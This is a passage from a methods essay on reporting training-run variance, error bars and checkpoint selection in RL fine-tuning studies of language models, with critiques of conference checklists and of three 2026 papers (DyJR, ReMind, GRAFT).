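| What changed between runs (training seed, starting checkpoint, answer sampling, test date) | Decide whether the ± includes training noise, and so whether the claim can be about the recipe |
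| Every run's score | Recalculate the mean and deviation, pair runs by seed, pool them with other results |
| The definition of ±, including the divisor | Turn the ± into an interval |
| The interval for the gap, the method, and what it counts as one independent result | Check that the analysis didn't treat repeated tests as extra training runs |
| The numbers of questions and of answers per question | Estimate answer noise |
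| Failed, stopped and discarded runs | Recalculate the mean with the failures included |
| How the team chose each checkpoint, and on which questions | Estimate how much the choice inflated the score |
| Results for each question in each run | Calculate an interval for new questions |

The mean and standard deviation don't determine the three scores. A result of 71.8 ± 0.7 fits 71.1, 71.8 and 72.5, but it also fits 71.4, 71.4 and 72.6.

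Discarding a run can greatly change a result. Suppose the laboratory trained a fourth model, which collapsed to 41.8, and left it out. With that run included, the result is 64.3 ± 15.0. There are good reasons to drop a run, such as a broken disk, but readers can judge the reason only if the paper gives it.

Per-question results matter most for claims about new questions. For example, two recipes might each score near 70% on 500 questions, with three models per recipe, eight answers per question from each model, and the variances of the earlier planning example. For these six models, the 95% interval for the gap between the recipes on new questions is ± 1.5 points if the recipes' success rates on individual questions have a correlation of 0.9, and ± 4.2 points if they are unrelated. Readers can check which case is closer to the truth if they have a file with one row per question and one column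 per run.

A complete report of the running example, with invented details, could read:

> We trained each recipe three times from one supervised checkpoint, changing the seed for data order and answer sampling. Our recipe scored 72.5, 71.1 and 71.8 (mean 71.8, sample standard deviation 0.7). The baseline scored 69.7, 70.5 and 70.1 (mean 70.1, sample standard deviation 0.4). The gap is 1.7 points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.1, Welch's t-test on the six run averages). We tested the final checkpoint of every run on 500 questions, with eight answers per question. We restarted one run after a hardware fault and discarded no finished runs. Per-question results are in the code repository.

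### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, rejects papers that leave out its checklist. In the 2026 version, it asks authors whether they report error bars, which source of variation the bars cover, how they calculated them, and whether they are standard deviations or standard errors. Authors may choose the source of variation, so those whose bars come from repeated tests of one checkpoint can truthfully answer yes. The question was more specific in 2021, when it was a single line that gave repeated runs with different random seeds as its example. Recht (2025) quotes that line in *standard error of what now*, a critique of the growing list of statistical rules.

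NeurIPS prefers "2-sigma" error bars to a stated 96% interval when researchers haven't verified that errors follow a bell curve. This advice works badly for three runs, because the range within two standard errors of the sample mean contains the true mean only 82% of the time, even when scores do follow a bell curve.

Other guidelines cover different parts of the minimum report:

- ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, for papers on language processing, asks authors to make clear whether a result is a single run, an average or the best of several seeds. It also asks for the number of test examples, the method of choosing the model, and the computing budget for all experiments, including those that didn't lead to the final results.
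- The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* asks for the exact number of training runs and evaluation runs, a distinction that the NeurIPS question doesn't require.
- AAAI's *Reproducibility Checklist*, in its 2023 wording, asks for the number of runs, a measure of variation and a suitable statistical test. Its example is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which can't give a two-sided p below 0.25 with three pairs of runs.
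- IJCAI's *Reproducibility* guidelines for 2026 ask for code, data and hyperparameters, but not for the number of runs or their variation.

NeurIPS, ACL Rolling Review and IJCAI don't ask for each run's score or for per-question results.

The conferences also accept "no" as an answer. NeurIPS gives this example of a proper justification: "error bars are not reported because it would be too computationally expensive". *ToolSearcher* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to improve tool selection, gives the same sentence as its justification. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its Evaluations & Datasets track that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection, and that authors generally deserve credit for being open about limitations.

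Other papers justify their checklist answers in ways that leave the training noise unknown. *Focal Reward* (2026) averages its main results over several evaluation runs, cites the cost of repeating all the training, and promises to report variation across training runs for the main comparison "where feasible". *Composition-RL* (2026) refers to the standard way of reporting pass@1. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) says it reports average performance over multiple runs, but an average doesn't show how much the runs vary. These cases are too few to estimate a compliance rate, but they show that a paper can complete the checklist without reporting training noise.

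Accepting "no" is sensible, since an honest "no" misleads less than a "yes" based on repeated tests of one model. Cost is a fair reason for not training ten models, but it doesn't excuse leaving out the per-question results or an estimate of answer noise, which require no further training.

### Three papers from 2026

DyJR changes GRPO to discourage the model from abandoning recent successful answers. *DyJR* (2026) reports three training runs for each of four methods, defines its ± as the sample standard deviation and labels single-run results. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, DyJR scored 34.1 ± 0.3 and Ex-GRPO, the next best of the four, scored 32.6 ± 0.2. The paper includes no formal test and warns that three runs provide "only a limited estimate of training variability". The warning is right, but DyJR's lead is almost six pooled standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval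 of 0.9 to 2.1 points, so the paper could have made a stronger claim on these benchmarks.

The paper prints individual runs for Ex-GRPO and another rival, but not for DyJR or GRPO. Readers can use these runs to check whether the standard deviation was calculated with n − 1 or n. Ex-GRPO scored 10.4, 8.5 and 11.1 on the HMMT25 competition problems, which gives a standard deviation of 1.3 with n − 1, matching the printed value, and 1.1 with n.

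The main omission is GRPO's standard deviation on the six-benchmark average, which a reader needs to judge the headline gain of 4.3 points. The deviations on the individual benchmarks limit how large it can be, because the standard deviation of an average can't exceed the average of the standard deviations, which is 1.3 points for GRPO. Even if the missing figure is that large, Welch's confidence interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 7 points, which excludes zero.

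The team also chose checkpoints using the same benchmarks it reports, which could have inflated the scores. But every run of the four repeated methods did best at the final checkpoint, step 240, so always taking the last one would have given the same results. Readers know this only because the paper describes the procedure.

**ReMind** periodically returns to problems the model has already mastered. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) first compared one run of each method on eight image-and-text benchmarks, where ReMind averaged 64.06 and GRPO 60.25. They then trained ReMind with three new seeds, which averaged 64.18 ± 0.03, and reported every benchmark score for each seed. Because these statistics exclude the original run, the new runs are an independent check on it. Their average is slightly higher, so there is no sign that the original score was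 lucky.

The standard deviation of 0.03 greatly understates the likely training noise. Deviations on single benchmarks reach 1.20 points, and if the benchmarks vary independently, the eight-benchmark average should have a deviation of about 0.21. Three runs would then give 0.03 or less only about 2% of the time. It happened here because seed 2 scored 2.38 points higher than seed 1 on WeMath but lower on six of the other seven benchmarks, and the differences almost exactly cancelled.

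With a standard deviation of 0.21 points, two single runs have to differ by about 0.8 points to be distinguishable. The paper's 0.36-point advantage for reviewing in bursts over reviewing at every step could therefore be noise.

The larger problem is that GRPO has only one run. Seven rival methods, also with one run each, beat it by 0.8 to 3.2 points, and two simple controls that reviewed randomly chosen earlier problems beat it too. All nine may be better than GRPO, or the GRPO run may have been unlucky. If GRPO's σ is 1.5 points, the interval for ReMind's gain is roughly 1 to 7 points, and the gain stops being significant at a σ of about 2. ReMind probably helps, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The three extra runs would have been more informative if the team had used two of them for GRPO.

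**GRAFT**, the method from Jang and colleagues, lets a model learn from another model's answers when all of its own attempts fail. Their main table uses the first training run of each method, tested five times. An appendix gives means and deviations over three training runs. For one of the models, SmolLM3-3B, trained alongside Qwen3-1.7B, the five-benchmark averages are:

| Source of the ± | GRPO | GRAFT | Gap, with 95% interval |
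|---|---|---|---|
| Five tests of the first run | 32.60 ± 0.49 | 37.06 ± 0.67 | 4.5 (3.6 to 5.3) |
| Three training runs | 32.15 ± 1.48 | 36.12 ± 0.85 | 4.0 (0.9 to 7.0) |

The gap barely changes, but the interval becomes more than three times as wide. On MATH500 alone, GRPO's standard deviation rises from 0.52 to 2.78 points. A reader who interprets the main table's ± as training noise would expect the gain to be much more repeatable than the appendix supports.

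The appendix also allows a check on the headline figure. Across six comparisons (two models in each of three pairs), the average gain is 2.1 points in the first runs and 1.9 over all three, so the second and third runs must have averaged about 1.7. Reporting the first run is much better than reporting the best one, but once three runs exist, their means belong in the main table.

### Wording that the evidence permits

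| Evidence | Permitted wording | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| One training run each | "In one run each, the new recipe scored 1.7 points higher." | "The new recipe improves accuracy." |
| One checkpoint of each model, tested three times | "This checkpoint scores higher than that one on these questions." | "Our training method is better." |
| Three training runs each, large gap | "On these tasks, SPICE raised the success rate by 19 to 23 points." | "SPICE raises success by 20.8 points on tasks of this kind." |
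| Three training runs each, small gap | "The recipes differed by 0.5 points (95% interval −0.9 to 1.9), so we can't tell which is better." | "Our recipe is slightly better" or "The recipes perform equally well." |
| Three training runs against an unrepeated baseline | "All three ReMind runs scored about 3.9 points above our single GRPO run." | "ReMind improves on GRPO by 3.93 ± 0.03 points." |

"Large" here means well above the three-run threshold of 2.27 pooled deviations. Model A's lead of 2.98 is significant, but not by much. The paper should print the interval next to the claim and avoid words such as "clearly".

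### Checking a published claim

When a paper prints only means and deviations, the most useful order is to start with problems that no calculation can fix:

1. Find out what the team repeated. If it only tested one checkpoint several times, the claim can only be about that checkpoint.
2. Look at the baseline. A single baseline run, weaker tuning or an unsuitable harness can explain a whole gap, however small the new method's deviation is.
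3. Calculate a rough interval for the gap.
4. Compare the deviations with the expected answer noise.
5. Convert the gap into questions. On 500 questions, 1.7 points is eight or nine questions, while on the 30 problems of AIME a single one is worth 3.3 points.
6. Count the checkpoints, benchmarks and settings from which the team could have picked its best result.

For the rough interval, square the two printed deviations, add them and take the square root. For A and B this gives √(0.7² + 0.4²) = 0.81. Then multiply by a factor that depends on what the ± means. These factors are for three runs each and similar σ:

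| Meaning of ± | Factor | 95% interval for the 1.7-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sample standard deviation (n − 1) | 1.60 | 0.4 to 3.0 |
| Standard deviation with divisor n | 1.96 | 0.1 to 3.3 |
| Standard error | 2.78 | −0.5 to 3.9 |
| Half-width of each mean's 95% t interval | 0.65 | 1.2 to 2.2 |

If the paper doesn't define its ±, a cautious reader should use the standard-error row. If the interval for the gap excludes zero in that row, the conclusion doesn't depend on what the ± means.

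The check for suspiciously small deviations starts from the variance of a single answer, p(1 − p), about half of which was answer noise in the planning example. With N questions and K answers to each, the expected answer noise is then roughly

√(p(1 − p) / 2NK)

The GRAFT results suggest that this is a fair approximation for mathematics. The main table has 27 standard deviations for MATH500, each from five tests with eight answers per question. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.47 to 0.56 points, depending on the model's accuracy, and the pooled value from the table is 0.47.

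Scores from three training runs tested with sampled answers should usually vary by at least this much. The chance that the measured standard deviation s falls below a tenth of the true value σ is only 1%. Suppose a paper reports 71.8 ± 0.1 over three training runs, with one answer to each of 500 questions. The expected answer noise is 1.4 points, so a deviation this small should occur about 1% of the time or less. The ± may be something other than a standard deviation, each score may average many answers, or the runs may not have been separate, as with the seed bug in Li's experiments. A long results table will contain a few tiny deviations by chance, so a single one is a reason to look more closely, not proof of an error. The formula doesn't apply to repeated greedy tests of one checkpoint, which can agree exactly.

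The GRAFT paper's abstract states that the method "consistently improves both models over GRPO", by 2.1 points on average and up to 4.5, but those figures come from one training run per method. Jang and colleagues also tested each run every five steps on the same five benchmarks they report, and kept the checkpoint with the best average. They then retested that checkpoint, which removes lucky answers from its score, but they may still have chosen one that happens to suit those questions.

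Over three training runs, GRAFT has the higher mean in all six comparisons. Welch's interval excludes zero in four of them, and only two remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for six tests. A version that the evidence supports is:

> Over three training runs per method, GRAFT's average score on these five benchmarks was higher than GRPO's for both models in all three pairs, by 0.9 to 4.0 points (mean 1.9). The 95% interval, uncorrected for multiple tests, excluded zero in four of the six comparisons. For every run, we report the checkpoint with the best average on the same benchmarks.
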